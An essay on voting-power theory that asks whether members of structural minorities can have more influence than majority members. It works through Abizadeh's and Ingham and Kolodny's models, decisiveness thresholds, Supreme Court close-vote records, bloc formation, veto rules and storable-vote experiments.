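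To draw the contrast with clean water, Abizadeh imagines one person coming to want kombucha while everyone else's tastes stay the same. But if only one person's preferences change, the immobile owner fails the test too. A fair comparison would change the tastes of a whole town in one case and the interests of all the small owners in the other. Taxes would then change, while the pipes would still carry water. The contrast still holds, but it now shows that tax policy responds to the owners as a group, which nobody disputes.

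Backtracking is plainly a mistake in judging a single act such as Jones's prayer, but questions about social position may require us to imagine a different past. Bernstein, in *Social Dependence*, discusses whether people would have called Barack Obama "articulate" in 2008 if he had not been black. To ask what would have happened if an alarm clock had not gone off, we change that one event and leave everything before it alone. But race involves history, stereotypes and relations with other people as well as skin colour, so Bernstein says we also have to vary Obama's name, the way he presented himself and his political roots in Chicago. Bernstein thinks it is unclear whether David Lewis's standard method for judging what would have happened suits questions about social position. That method gives priority to situations that match the actual world exactly over as large a region as possible.

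This gives us good reason to ask what would have happened to a white voter who had been born black in the same society. That person would have lost every plebiscite. The answer shows how much social position affects success, but the person could not have changed a result in either life. Abizadeh's question is different because it changes a person's preferences while keeping them in the *same* position. We can also ask what would have happened if white people in general had opposed white supremacy. The measure would have failed, and we can see this without backtracking because the question already changes the whole group's votes. Neither answer shows that a single white voter has more power than a single black voter.

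Still, Abizadeh's view that the white voters have more than luck is partly right. A white child in this society does not yet know what they will want as an adult, but they can expect the law to match it, because whatever shapes their wishes will probably shape other white people's too. A black child can expect the opposite. Unlike the benefit of clean water, this advantage covers many possible wishes, but it lasts only as long as the person agrees with the other white people. A white adult who turns against white supremacy loses to the same majority as the black voters, and being white gives them no more control over the result.

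Abizadeh adopts the political theorist Peter Morriss's view that one purpose of the concept of power is practical, and suggests that people can get what they want by shaping the preferences of those with elicitory power. This works with the old mafia boss, because changing his mind would change what his henchmen do. But lobbying the immobile owner would be a waste of time, because only the mobile owners' preferences affect the government.

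Another purpose of the concept is to allocate blame. Abizadeh suspects that it is inappropriate to resent people who have power only because others share their preferences, although we might still ask them to help prevent harm. A third purpose is to evaluate social arrangements, and a lasting match between one group's wishes and the law clearly matters for that. But we can criticise that match without saying that each member of the group has power over the law.

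One can reject the power-of-numbers thesis and still accept that social structures can make some individuals more powerful than others. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a society in which prejudiced drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to black ones. Kolodny says that white people there have greater power "in comparison with" black people, even if they have no power over them. We can see this difference without imagining a different past: a white person who puts out a thumb may get a lift, while a black person will not. In the plebiscite, by contrast, a white voter and a black voter who cast the same vote both have zero chance of changing the result.

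## When a member of a structural minority has more influence

In the plebiscite on white supremacy, every vote is certain. In Ingham and Kolodny's five-member example, not every vote is certain, and a person who usually loses can have more expected influence than one who usually wins.

The five have equal votes and decide by majority. Voter 1 belongs to a structural minority and the other four to a structural majority. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose whatever voter 1 supports. Voters 2 and 3 always vote together, usually with voters 4 and 5, but with probability *p* they join voter 1.

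| Division | Result for voter 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 against 4 and 5 | wins 3–2 | *p* |
| 1 against 2, 3, 4 and 5 | loses 4–1 | 1 − *p* |

Since *p* is below 1/2, voter 1 loses more often than not. Ingham and Kolodny describe the case abstractly but suggest an illustration. Voter 1 belongs to a racial minority, and on every measure one of the two outcomes would benefit voter 1 at the expense of voters 4 and 5. When people frame the question in racial terms, as they usually do, voters 2 and 3 side with voters 4 and 5. Otherwise, voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1.

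### Four votes and a threshold

The comparison uses Abizadeh's efficacy scores, which are 1, 3/4 and 3/5 for winning sides of three, four and five. Suppose voter 1 favours the measure. Voters 4 and 5 will then vote no, while voters 2 and 3 will both vote yes with probability *p*. To find what voter 1 or voter 5 would achieve by voting differently, we change only that vote, since backtracking would credit people with abilities they lack.

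| Vote | If 2 and 3 vote yes (probability *p*) | If 2 and 3 vote no (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes yes | wins 3–2, scores 1 | loses, scores 0 | *p* |
| Voter 1 votes no | wins 3–2, scores 1 | wins 5–0, scores 3/5 | 3/5 + 2*p*/5 |
| Voter 5 votes yes | wins 4–1, scores 3/4 | loses, scores 0 | 3*p*/4 |
| Voter 5 votes no | loses, scores 0 | wins 4–1, scores 3/4 | 3(1 − *p*)/4 |

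A yes from voter 1 always has more expected efficacy than a yes from voter 5, because *p* is more than three quarters of *p*. A no from voter 1 has more than a no from voter 5 if

3/5 + 2*p*/5 > 3/4 − 3*p*/4

Collecting the terms in *p* gives 23*p*/20 > 3/20, so *p* must be greater than 3/23, or about 0.13. If voters 2 and 3 join voter 1 in more than about 13 percent of plebiscites, voter 1 has more expected efficacy than voter 5, whichever way the two of them vote. If voter 1 opposes the measure, yes and no swap places and the threshold stays the same.

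Below the threshold, the comparison is mixed. When *p* is 0.1, voter 1 has more influence with a yes vote (0.1 compared with 0.075) but less with a no vote (0.64 compared with 0.675).

The appendix to the article replaces Abizadeh's scores with any others that are above zero and fall as the winning side grows. Let *f*₃, *f*₄ and *f*₅ be the scores for a vote on a winning side of three, four and five. Voter 1 is then ahead on both votes if

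*p* > (*f*₄ − *f*₅) ÷ (*f*₃ + *f*₄ − *f*₅)

The right-hand side is always between 0 and 1/2, because *f*₄ − *f*₅ is positive and smaller than *f*₃. So for any such scale, there are values of *p* at which voter 1 usually loses and still has more expected efficacy than voter 5. (The appendix misprints Abizadeh's score for a 4–1 result as 4/5. The correct figure is 3/4, as in the main text. With 4/5, the threshold would be 1/6.)

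Under Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, which are 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for majorities of three, four and five, the threshold is 1/7. If only decisive votes count, *f*₄ and *f*₅ are zero and the threshold disappears, so voter 1 has more influence than voter 5 for every *p* above zero. Partial credit therefore makes it harder for the minority voter to have more influence, because it gives voter 5 credit for taking part in 4–1 wins.

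### The same five voters on every measure

Ingham and Kolodny compare only voters 1 and 5. The remaining figures for the five voters, and for the variants of the example, are calculations from their model and not findings of their article. With *p* at 0.3, the main measures give these scores:

| | Voter 1 | Voters 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of being decisive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
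| Expected efficacy of a vote for the side voter 1 favours | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Expected efficacy of a vote for the other side | 0.72 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| Recursive measure, applied to the divisions that occur | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| Prediction value | −0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf score | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Voter 1 wins least often but is decisive in every win. Voter 5 wins 70 percent of the time but is never decisive, because the other four voters always split 3–1. In Barry's terms, voter 5's success is entirely luck, while voter 1 has no luck. *Success versus decisiveness* suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better word for winning without being decisive, as voter 5 does. A lobbyist who could change one person's vote would reverse the result 30 percent of the time by picking voter 1, 2 or 3, and never by picking voter 4 or 5.

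The last row is the same for everyone because the rule counts all five votes equally. In Peter Morriss's terms, which Kaniovski and Leech adopt, the five voters have the same "ability" but differ in "ableness", their power given how the others actually behave. Voter 1 has more ableness than voter 5.

The prediction value puts voter 1 last, because a yes from voter 1 is a sign that the measure will probably fail.

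Voters 2 and 3 are the swing voters, and each has at least as much influence as voter 1. All three are decisive equally often. A vote for voter 1's side has an expected efficacy of *p* whichever of them casts it. A vote for the other side has an expected efficacy of 3/4 + *p*/4 if a swing voter casts it, which is more than voter 1's 3/5 + 2*p*/5 for every *p* below 1. The example therefore shows that voter 1 is better placed than the members of the majority who never change sides, but not that being in the minority is the best position.

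Voter 1 can also be compared with the average member of the majority, voters 2 to 5. For a vote for voter 1's side, the majority's average expected efficacy is 7*p*/8, which is always less than voter 1's. For a vote for the other side, the average is 3/4 − *p*/4, and voter 1's is higher once *p* is above 3/13, or about 0.23. At *p* = 0.3, voter 1 has a higher expected efficacy than the majority's average on both votes.

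A small change to the example extends the comparison from an average to every individual. Suppose that voter 1 still gets two allies with probability *p*, but every pair of the other four voters is equally likely, as different issues might detach different people from the majority. With *p* at 0.3, voter 1 still wins and is decisive 30 percent of the time, while each of the others now wins 85 percent of the time and is decisive 15 percent of the time. Once *p* is above 3/13, voter 1 has more expected efficacy on both votes than anyone else. So a member of a structural minority can have more influence than every member of the majority, provided that no fixed pair of swing voters shares in all the close wins.

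### Two ways to apply the recursive measure

In the row for the recursive measure, voter 5 scores well above voter 1. When each division is weighted by its probability, as in Abizadeh and Vetta's general definition, voter 1 scores *p* and voter 5 scores 3(1 − *p*)/4. Voter 1 then scores higher only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

The two thresholds differ because the calculations compare different votes. The recursive measure scores the votes people actually cast, so it compares voter 1's yes with voter 5's no. Ingham and Kolodny compare yes with yes and no with no, which includes a vote that voter 1 would not want to cast. With *p* at 0.3, that unwanted vote has an expected efficacy of 0.72, of which 0.42 is partial credit for joining a side that would have won anyway.

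The recursive measure records who took part in the results, and it puts voter 5 ahead at most values of *p*. Ingham and Kolodny's method better reflects what each person could do. But a sceptic could fairly object that voter 1's lead under that method depends partly on credit for votes that neither changed anything nor expressed what voter 1 wanted. The chance of being decisive avoids this objection because it gives no partial credit and is the same whichever way voter 1 votes. It also shows the clearest gap, at 0.3 to 0.

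Even with backtracking, the power-of-numbers thesis doesn't fully hold here. Either vote then has an expected efficacy of *p* for voter 1 and 3(1 − *p*)/4 for voter 5, the same as on the recursive measure. If *p* is 0.45, voter 5 is in the majority 55 percent of the time, but voter 1 still has the higher expected efficacy, 0.45 to 0.41.

Ingham and Kolodny recommend measuring a voter's overall power by averaging over circumstances, which lowers the threshold slightly. If voter 1 supports half of the measures and opposes the other half, a yes vote and a no vote have the same average efficacy. That average is 3/10 + 7*p*/10 for voter 1 and 3/8 for voter 5, so voter 1 has the higher average when *p* is above 3/28, or about 0.11.

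### Winning the close votes

The example depends on a general fact about majority rule with an odd number of voters. We can compare two voters, *i* and *j*, by looking at how everyone else votes.

1. Voter *i* is decisive if all the others, including *j*, split evenly.
2. Without *i* and *j*, an odd number of voters remain, so they cannot tie. For *j* to make the split even, they must be divided by exactly one vote and *j* must be on the trailing side.
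3. In the same way, *j* is decisive if the remaining voters are divided by one vote and *i* is on the trailing side.

Voter *i* is therefore decisive more often than voter *j* if and only if *j* is on the trailing side more often than *i* when the remaining voters are split by one vote. This holds no matter how the votes are correlated. In the five-voter example, voters 2, 3 and 4 are split by one vote only when 2 and 3 vote with voter 1. Voter 5 is then always on the trailing side and voter 1 never is.

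Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, a person is decisive exactly when they are on the winning side of a result settled by one vote. The voter who wins more of those results is decisive more often, regardless of how they fare in other votes. A member of a minority can therefore have more influence than a member of the majority if they lose mostly lopsided votes and win more of the votes settled by one.

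In the term that began in October 2024, United States Supreme Court justices had very different records in lopsided and close cases. *The Statistics* (2025), the *Harvard Law Review*'s annual tally of the Court's votes, lists how often each justice agreed with the result in non-unanimous cases and which five justices formed the majority in each of the eight 5–4 decisions.

| Justice | Agreed with the result in nonunanimous cases | Times in the majority in eight 5–4 decisions |
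|---|---|---|
| Roberts | 92.3% | 7 |
| Kavanaugh | 89.7% | 4 |
| Barrett | 82.1% | 3 |
| Kagan | 74.4% | 5 |
| Thomas | 61.5% | 2 |
| Alito | 60.5% | 2 |
| Sotomayor | 56.4% | 6 |
| Jackson | 48.7% | 5 |
| Gorsuch | 48.6% | 6 |

Jackson and Gorsuch were on the winning side least often but were decisive more often than Kavanaugh or Barrett. Only Roberts was both often on the winning side and decisive in nearly all the close cases.

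Eight cases are too few to reveal a stable pattern, and changing two votes could have put Kavanaugh ahead of Jackson. Jackson and Gorsuch were also not a minority over the whole term. Epstein, Martin and Nelson (2025), in *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term*, found that 42 percent of the argued cases were unanimous. With those included, Jackson was in the majority 71 percent of the time and Gorsuch 76 percent. Their rules for counting cases differ slightly from the *Review*'s, and they put Gorsuch in the majority in 58 percent of the nonunanimous cases. The record does show that a ranking by wins can differ greatly from a ranking by decisive votes in a real body as well as in a constructed example.

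It also shows that winning close votes differs from holding moderate views. If the justices lined up from left to right and every case divided them along that line, the one in the middle would be in the majority of every 5–4 decision. Epstein and colleagues report estimates in which Barrett is the most likely median justice of the term, with a probability of 0.35, but she was in only three of the eight majorities. Three of the eight consisted of Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch and Jackson, who are not adjacent on any such line.

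### One vote too many

A close vote counts toward decisiveness only if the margin is exactly one vote, which is common in a body of five but unusual in a larger one. Suppose an assembly has 101 members, including ten swing voters who always vote together. These ten usually side with the larger of two opposed camps, but they join the smaller one 10 percent of the time.

| Smaller camp | Larger camp | Result when the swing voters join the smaller camp | Who is then decisive |
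|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 50 | smaller camp wins 51–50 | the smaller camp and the swing voters |
| 42 | 49 | smaller camp wins 52–49 | nobody |
| 40 | 51 | smaller camp loses 51–50 | the larger camp |

In the first assembly, every member of the smaller camp is decisive 10 percent of the time and no member of the larger camp ever is. On Abizadeh's scores, members of the smaller camp are ahead on both votes as long as the swing voters join them more than 1.4 percent of the time, which is far lower than the 3/23 threshold. But if one member moves from the larger camp to the smaller, the smaller camp loses its advantage in decisiveness, even though it still wins just as often. If one member moves the other way, the smaller camp always loses and the larger camp gets all the decisive votes.

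In a large electorate, under a realistic forecast, a camp is almost as likely to lose by one vote as to win by one, so members of the two camps have nearly the same chance of being decisive. The minority result therefore applies mainly to boards, panels and committees, where a single vote is a large share of the total and observers may know quite well who sides with whom.

### If the swing voters decide separately

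Even in a body of five, the result depends on how voters 2 and 3 behave. In Ingham and Kolodny's example they always vote the same way, so voter 1 never loses narrowly. Suppose instead that each decides independently and joins voter 1 with probability *s*.

- Both join with probability *s*². Voter 1 wins 3–2 and is decisive.
- Exactly one joins with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). Voter 1 loses 3–2, and voters 4 and 5 are decisive.
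- Neither joins with probability (1 − *s*)². Voter 1 loses 4–1 and nobody is decisive.

Voter 1 is decisive more often than voter 5 if *s*² is greater than 2*s*(1 − *s*), which requires *s* > 2/3. Voter 1 wins with probability *s*², and so usually loses only if *s* is below √(1/2), or about 0.707. So the result holds only in the narrow range between 2/3 and about 0.707. At *s* = 0.69, voter 1 wins 48 percent of the time and is decisive equally often, while voter 5 is decisive 43 percent of the time. Each swing voter is decisive 69 percent of the time, since that is how often the other swing voter joins voter 1 and leaves the rest tied.

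On Abizadeh's scores, even this narrow range disappears. If exactly one swing voter has joined voter 1, voter 5 could pass the measure by voting for it, so a yes from voter 5 has an expected efficacy of 3*s*²/4 + 2*s*(1 − *s*). Voter 1's yes has an expected efficacy of *s*², which is higher only if *s* is above 8/9. Voter 1 would then win at least 79 percent of the time and would no longer be in a minority.

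Between full independence and voting as one, the range depends on the correlation between the swing voters' decisions to join voter 1.

| Correlation between the swing voters | Voter 1 is decisive more often than voter 5 if *s* is above | Voter 1 usually loses if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.618 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.581 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

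When the correlation is 2/3 or more, voter 1 is decisive more often than voter 5 at any *s* above zero. Members of a minority thus benefit when their occasional allies join them together, in numbers just large enough to win, and otherwise do not join them. Allies who join one at a time mostly produce narrow defeats, in which the minority's opponents are decisive.

### When everyone votes independently

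The five-voter example also relies on voters 4 and 5 opposing voter 1 every time. A looser kind of minority can arise when everyone votes independently but most people lean in one direction. Suppose three people decide by majority. Two each vote yes with probability 0.8, and the third votes yes with probability 0.2. The third person wins 48 percent of the time, and the others each win 84 percent of the time.

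The third person is decisive if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Each of the others is decisive if the third person disagrees with their usual ally, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. In this case, the member of the minority has less than half as much influence as a member of the majority, because the two majority members usually agree with each other and the third person usually disagrees with them.

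Freixas and Pons, in *Using the multilinear extension to study some probabilistic power indices*, give formulas for comparing any two voters when all votes are independent. Let *yᵢ* and *yⱼ* be the chances that voters *i* and *j* vote yes. For majority rule with an odd number of voters, the formulas reduce to these:

*i*'s decisiveness − *j*'s = (*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*) × (chance that the rest favour yes by one vote − chance that they favour no by one vote)

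*i*'s success − *j*'s = (*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*) × (chance that most of the rest vote yes − chance that most of them vote no)

In a body of three, "the rest" is one person, so the second brackets in the two formulas are identical. Whoever wins more often is therefore also decisive more often, by the same amount (0.36 in the example). This means a minority member cannot have more influence than a majority member in a three-person body with independent votes. In a larger body they can, but only if the rest are more likely to favour one side overall yet more likely to favour the other by a single vote. This happens for independent swing voters in the range from 0.667 to 0.707.

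Under other voting rules, a member of a structural minority can have more influence in more cases. Freixas and Pons prove that, with three or more independent voters, success and decisiveness rank voters in the same order under every rule only if all are equally likely to vote yes. Under one of the rules in their proof, a three-member body passes a proposal if member 1 and at least one other member vote for it. Suppose member 1 votes yes with probability 0.3, member 2 with probability 0.2 and member 3 with probability 0.8.

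| | Chance of voting yes | Chance of success | Chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 2 | 0.2 | 0.668 | 0.06 |
| Member 3 | 0.8 | 0.428 | 0.24 |

Members 2 and 3 have identical rights under this rule. Member 3 usually loses because it supports most proposals and member 1 vetoes most of them. But when member 1 approves, member 2 is usually opposed, so member 3's vote decides the outcome. Member 3 therefore wins less often than member 2 but is decisive four times as often, even though the members' votes are uncorrelated.

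## How minorities prevail as groups

People who have little influence individually can still win if they act together. A group's influence is not the sum of its members' influence. In the plebiscite, none of the 2,000,001 white voters has any chance of being decisive, so their individual influences add up to zero, but together they settle the result.

The sum can also be far too large. Among a million independent voters who are equally likely to vote yes or no, each has a 0.0008 chance of being decisive. These chances add up to about 800, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Grimmett notes that one common argument for square-root voting weights seems to calculate a country's collective power in this way, and calls the step "open to discussion".

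Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, explain that adding the members' scores has no clear meaning, because the scores are chances of events that can happen together. In a body of five with equal votes, each member has a Penrose–Banzhaf score of 0.375. If two of them merge into a bloc, the bloc scores 0.75, the sum of their scores, as always happens when two voters merge. If three merge, they control every decision and score 1, less than the sum of 1.125.

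When one voter takes over other people's votes, only that voter's influence matters, and the takeover never reduces it. People who form a bloc by consent need a rule for how it will vote. Each member's influence is then their chance of changing the bloc's position multiplied by the bloc's chance of changing the result.

Leech and Leech (2006), in *Voting power and voting blocs*, calculate this for a legislature of 100 members that decides by simple majority. Without blocs, each member has a score of 0.080. If 13 members form a bloc that follows its own internal majority, each has a 0.226 chance of changing the bloc's position, and the bloc has a 0.835 chance of changing the result. Each member's score is the product, 0.188, which is more than twice the score without blocs, even though the bloc's score of 0.835 is lower than the sum of its members' separate scores, 1.03.

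Members of a bloc have the most influence when it has 13 members. In a larger bloc, each member has too little say over how the bloc votes. Voters outside the bloc lose influence as it grows, and have almost none once it has more than about 20 members. Gelman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because a group of voters can gain by forming a bloc while the average influence of all voters falls.

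A rival bloc can cancel the advantage. If one bloc has 30 members and another grows beyond 32, members of the smaller bloc have less influence than those in neither bloc. This is a serious problem for a persistent minority, because its opponents usually vote together too.

### Completing a majority

Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and a proposal needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass it, as in the earlier example with shares of 48, 37 and 15 percent, so all three have a Penrose–Banzhaf score of 1/2. If every division is equally likely, each also has a 3/4 chance of success. *Voting Strength in the Finnish Parliament 1951—1966* (Sänkiaho, 1970) uses a similar case of three shareholders with 450, 450 and 100 shares.

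*A look at power*, an online mathematics text, gives an example from the Scottish Parliament, where five parties had 47, 46, 17, 16 and 2 seats and a majority required 65 votes. Each party's score is the fraction of the sixteen ways the other four could vote in which its votes would complete a majority. From the largest party to the smallest, the scores are 9/16, 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 3/16. The Greens, with 2 seats, therefore had the same a priori power as the Liberal Democrats, with 16.

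A small party can also have no influence because of how the votes add up. The mathematics blog *Numbers and Shapes* describes the original voting rule of the European Economic Community. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

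The two-seat party's benefit in practice depends on how often the two large parties disagree. If they always disagree, it is decisive every time and always wins. If they disagree on 30 percent of proposals and unite against it on the rest, it is decisive on that 30 percent and wins only those. If they always unite against it, it has no influence and never wins.

When this mechanism works, the minority gains both. But the mechanism depends on divisions among everyone else, which the minority may be unable to create. The million black voters in the plebiscite would decide every question that split the white voters almost evenly, but white supremacy does not split them that way.

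### A bloc among voters who toss coins

Penrose worked out in 1946 how often a small "resolute" bloc wins if everyone else votes at random. Let *R* people vote together while *n* others each toss a fair coin. The others' margin, the difference between their yes and no votes, has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √*n*. The bloc loses only if they oppose it by more than *R* votes, so

chance that the bloc wins ≈ Φ(*R*/√*n*)

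Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. With a million other voters, the standard deviation is 1,000 votes, so a bloc of 1,000 people wins about 84 percent of the time. A bloc of 2,000, which is only 0.2 percent of the electorate, wins about 98 percent of the time.

This result depends on the other voters having no lean. If each of them votes against the bloc with probability 0.51, they oppose it by 20,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation still of about 1,000. To win, a bloc of 2,000 then needs that margin to fall about 18 standard deviations below its average.

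| Chance that each of 1,000,000 others opposes the bloc | Their average margin against it | Chance that a bloc of 2,000 wins | Bloc needed to win 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 98% | 2,000 |
| 0.501 | 2,000 | 50% | 4,000 |
| 0.502 | 4,000 | 2% | 6,000 |
| 0.505 | 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 12,000 |
| 0.510 | 20,000 | 1 in 10⁷² | 22,000 |

The lean matters more as the electorate grows, because the average margin increases in proportion to the number of voters, *n*, while random variation increases only with √*n*. Häggström and colleagues connect this to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Under the theorem, if voters choose independently and each favours one side with the same probability above one half, that side's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

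The bloc does little better if the others' lean is unknown and could go either way. If their chance of voting yes is centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, their margin has a standard deviation of about 40,000 votes. The bloc of 2,000 then wins 52 percent of the time. Switching sides would reverse the result in only 4 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent if each of the others tossed a fair coin.

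Much larger blocs can remain influential despite this uncertainty. In another of Sänkiaho's examples, one person owns 400 of a company's 1,000 shares, and 600 people own one each. If the 600 voted by tossing coins, the large shareholder would almost always be decisive. The Shapley–Shubik index, which allows for a shared leaning, still gives that person a value of 2/3.

A resolute bloc gains both influence and success when the rest of the electorate is almost evenly divided. A small party may be in this position on a question that most people have no opinion about. A persistent minority is usually not in this position, because the others lean against it, which is why it keeps being outvoted.

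### The power to block and the power to pass

Rules that require more than a simple majority let a minority win even when everyone else is against it, but only if it wants a proposal to fail. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguishes between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, sets out the measures, all of which treat every division as equally likely:

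- the body's power to act is the share of divisions in which the proposal passes;
- a voter's power to prevent action is the share of those passing divisions that the voter could turn into defeats;
- a voter's power to initiate action is the share of failing divisions that the voter could turn into passes.

Suppose a council has nine members, three of whom always vote as a bloc while the other six vote separately.

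| Votes needed to pass | Council's power to act | Bloc's power to block | Bloc's power to pass | Bloc's Penrose–Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.336 | 0.953 | 0.482 | 0.641 |
| 7 | 0.172 | 1 | 0.208 | 0.344 |
| 9 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Under simple majority, the bloc's power to block proposals equals its power to get them passed. Raising the requirement to seven votes gives the bloc a veto, but its power to get proposals passed falls by almost three quarters. The Penrose–Banzhaf score, which Leech shows to be the harmonic mean of these two powers, falls by more than half. Taken alone, that score suggests that the new rule weakens the minority, because it doesn't show the veto.

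The United Nations Security Council is an extreme case. Coleman found that its original rules nearly immobilised it and that enlarging it further reduced its power to act. The council originally had 11 members, and a proposal needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible divisions, or 2.8 percent, passed a proposal. With 15 members and nine votes needed, the figure is 2.6 percent. Each permanent member has complete power to block, but under the original rules its power to pass was 0.029.

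Low requirements have the opposite effect. In Leech's example, any member of a group may set off a fire alarm, so each member has complete power to start the alarm and hardly any power to prevent it. Such a rule suits a minority that wants to do something, such as open an inquiry, but it gives every other small group the same right.

Suppose the six other council members always oppose the three. If a proposal needs five votes to pass, the three lose every time, and voting differently would not change any result. If it needs seven, the three have a veto. They defeat everything the six propose, but nothing they propose passes. If each side makes half of the proposals, the three get their way on half of them, and as a group they could reverse those results by voting differently. The veto gives them both influence and success, but only in blocking changes.

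The value of a veto therefore depends on what the law already says. A three-quarters requirement would let the black voters in the plebiscite stop a proposal to introduce white supremacy. If white supremacy were already the law, the same requirement would protect it from a large majority that wanted to end it.

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in the working-paper version of *Minorities and Storable Votes*, add that between two fixed camps, a supermajority rule strict enough to stop the majority from winning alone produces a stalemate. Vote trading doesn't help the minority either, because a majority that already wins every vote has no reason to trade.

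### Minorities that hold out longer

One side may give way to avoid a stalemate. In *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement*, Eliaz, Ray and Razin (2007) study groups that must choose between two options when everyone prefers either option to no decision. Their examples include a jury that wants to avoid deadlock and an academic department that will lose a post if it cannot agree on a candidate.

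Each person either insists on their favourite or declares themselves neutral, which counts as support for both options. An option is acceptable if enough people support it. If only one option is acceptable, the group adopts it. If both are, a coin toss decides, and if neither is, the group deadlocks.

Insisting affects the result only if it is just enough to block the other option. If a person's own favourite is still acceptable, insisting then turns a coin toss into a certain win. If the other side has blocked that favourite, insisting causes deadlock. Suppose someone values their favourite at 10, the other option at 4 and deadlock at 0. Insisting gains them 3 in the first case, because a coin toss is worth 7 on average, and loses them 4 in the second, so they should insist only if the first case is at least 4/3 times as likely as the second.

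People with stronger preferences insist more readily, so intensity affects the outcome even though everyone has one vote. In this model, each person has a less than even chance of favouring the minority's option, but those who favour it do not care more on average than majority members. There is always an equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in which majority members insist more readily than minority members, so the larger side has both more people and more determination.

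A second kind of equilibrium, in which minority members insist more readily, must exist under three conditions:

- the rule requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity;
- the minority's expected share of the group is larger than the share needed to block an option;
- the group is large enough, which in many of the simulations meant about ten people.

For example, if an option needs 70 percent support, a minority expected to make up 40 percent of a large group meets the second condition, but one expected to make up 20 percent does not.

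Whenever minority members insist more readily than majority members, the minority's option wins more often than the majority's. The majority's greater numbers don't make up for its weaker determination, because people insist more readily only when they think the other side is less likely to block them. So when minority members insist more readily, fewer people must be insisting on the majority's option than on the minority's, even though more people prefer the majority's.

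A stricter voting rule may not help the minority, because it makes blocking easier for both sides. Eliaz and colleagues give an example with 1,000 people, each of whom has a 40 percent chance of favouring the minority's option. With one spread of intensities, an equilibrium that favours the minority exists when an option needs 700 supporters, but not when it needs 990. Under unanimity, whether such an equilibrium exists depends on how intensity varies from person to person. Under simple majority with an odd number of people, deadlock is impossible, so everyone insists on their favourite and the larger side wins.

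In the equilibrium that favours the minority, the others give way because the minority could block them, so it gains both success and influence. But the same group could also reach the equilibrium that favours the majority, and the model does not predict which will occur. If everyone expects the majority to stand firm, the minority gives way. The model also assumes that both sides dread deadlock, which is reasonable for a jury but not for the black voters, who would much prefer no decision to a new law establishing white supremacy.

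### Saving votes for what matters most

Storable votes let the strength of voters' preferences affect the outcome without risking deadlock. Everyone receives the same number of votes and may cast several of them on one proposal. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in the published version of *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give the example of a group of 55 people who favour three proposals and a group of 45 who oppose all three.

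| Proposal | Value of passing it to each of the 55 | Value of defeating it to each of the 45 | Total if it passes | Total if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Under majority rule, all three proposals pass, with a total value of 330. If the minority could defeat the third proposal, the total would rise to 410. A good rule would let the minority win when it cares a great deal and the majority cares little.

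In each round of the experiments, people voted on two proposals. Everyone had one regular vote for each proposal and two bonus votes to use on either. In most sessions, three people faced two opponents. The computer randomly chose how much each result was worth to each person, from 1 to 100, and revealed the value of the second proposal only after the first vote. People earned money according to the value of the results they won.

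Casella and colleagues work out how each side should vote if all its members have the same priorities. The three majority members should cast five votes between them on the first proposal if its value to them is below 50 and seven if it is above. The two minority members should cast two votes between them if its value to them is below 50 and six if it is above. The minority then wins the first proposal by 6 to 5 if it cares strongly about that proposal and the majority does not. If the reverse is true, the majority has only five of its 12 votes left for the second proposal, which the minority wins by 6 to 5. Each of these combinations has a probability of 1/4, so the minority should win a quarter of all proposals.

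The 11 sessions had 167 participants, all students at Caltech, UCLA or Princeton, and each session had 15 to 30 rounds. The members of each group had separate priorities in some sessions and shared priorities in others. In some of the sessions with shared priorities, group members could exchange messages or had one person vote for the whole group.

| Group sizes | Priorities within each group | Minority wins: predicted | Minority wins: actual | Minority member's payoff as a share of a majority member's |
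|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | separate | 19% | about 15% | 16–20% |
| 5 and 4 | separate | 25% | about 23% | 30% |
| 3 and 2 | shared | 25% | 22–26% | 32–44% |

Under simple majority rule, the figures in the last three columns would all be zero.

Casella and colleagues measured total welfare as the gain over deciding at random, as a share of the largest possible gain. Storable votes scored 2 percentage points higher than majority rule when group members shared priorities, less than the predicted 7, and 10 points lower when priorities were separate, close to the predicted loss of 9. When members' priorities differ, strong and weak feelings within a group partly cancel out, so the larger group more often has more at stake. The total welfare case for storable votes is therefore strongest for minorities whose members share priorities, though even there the measured gain was small.

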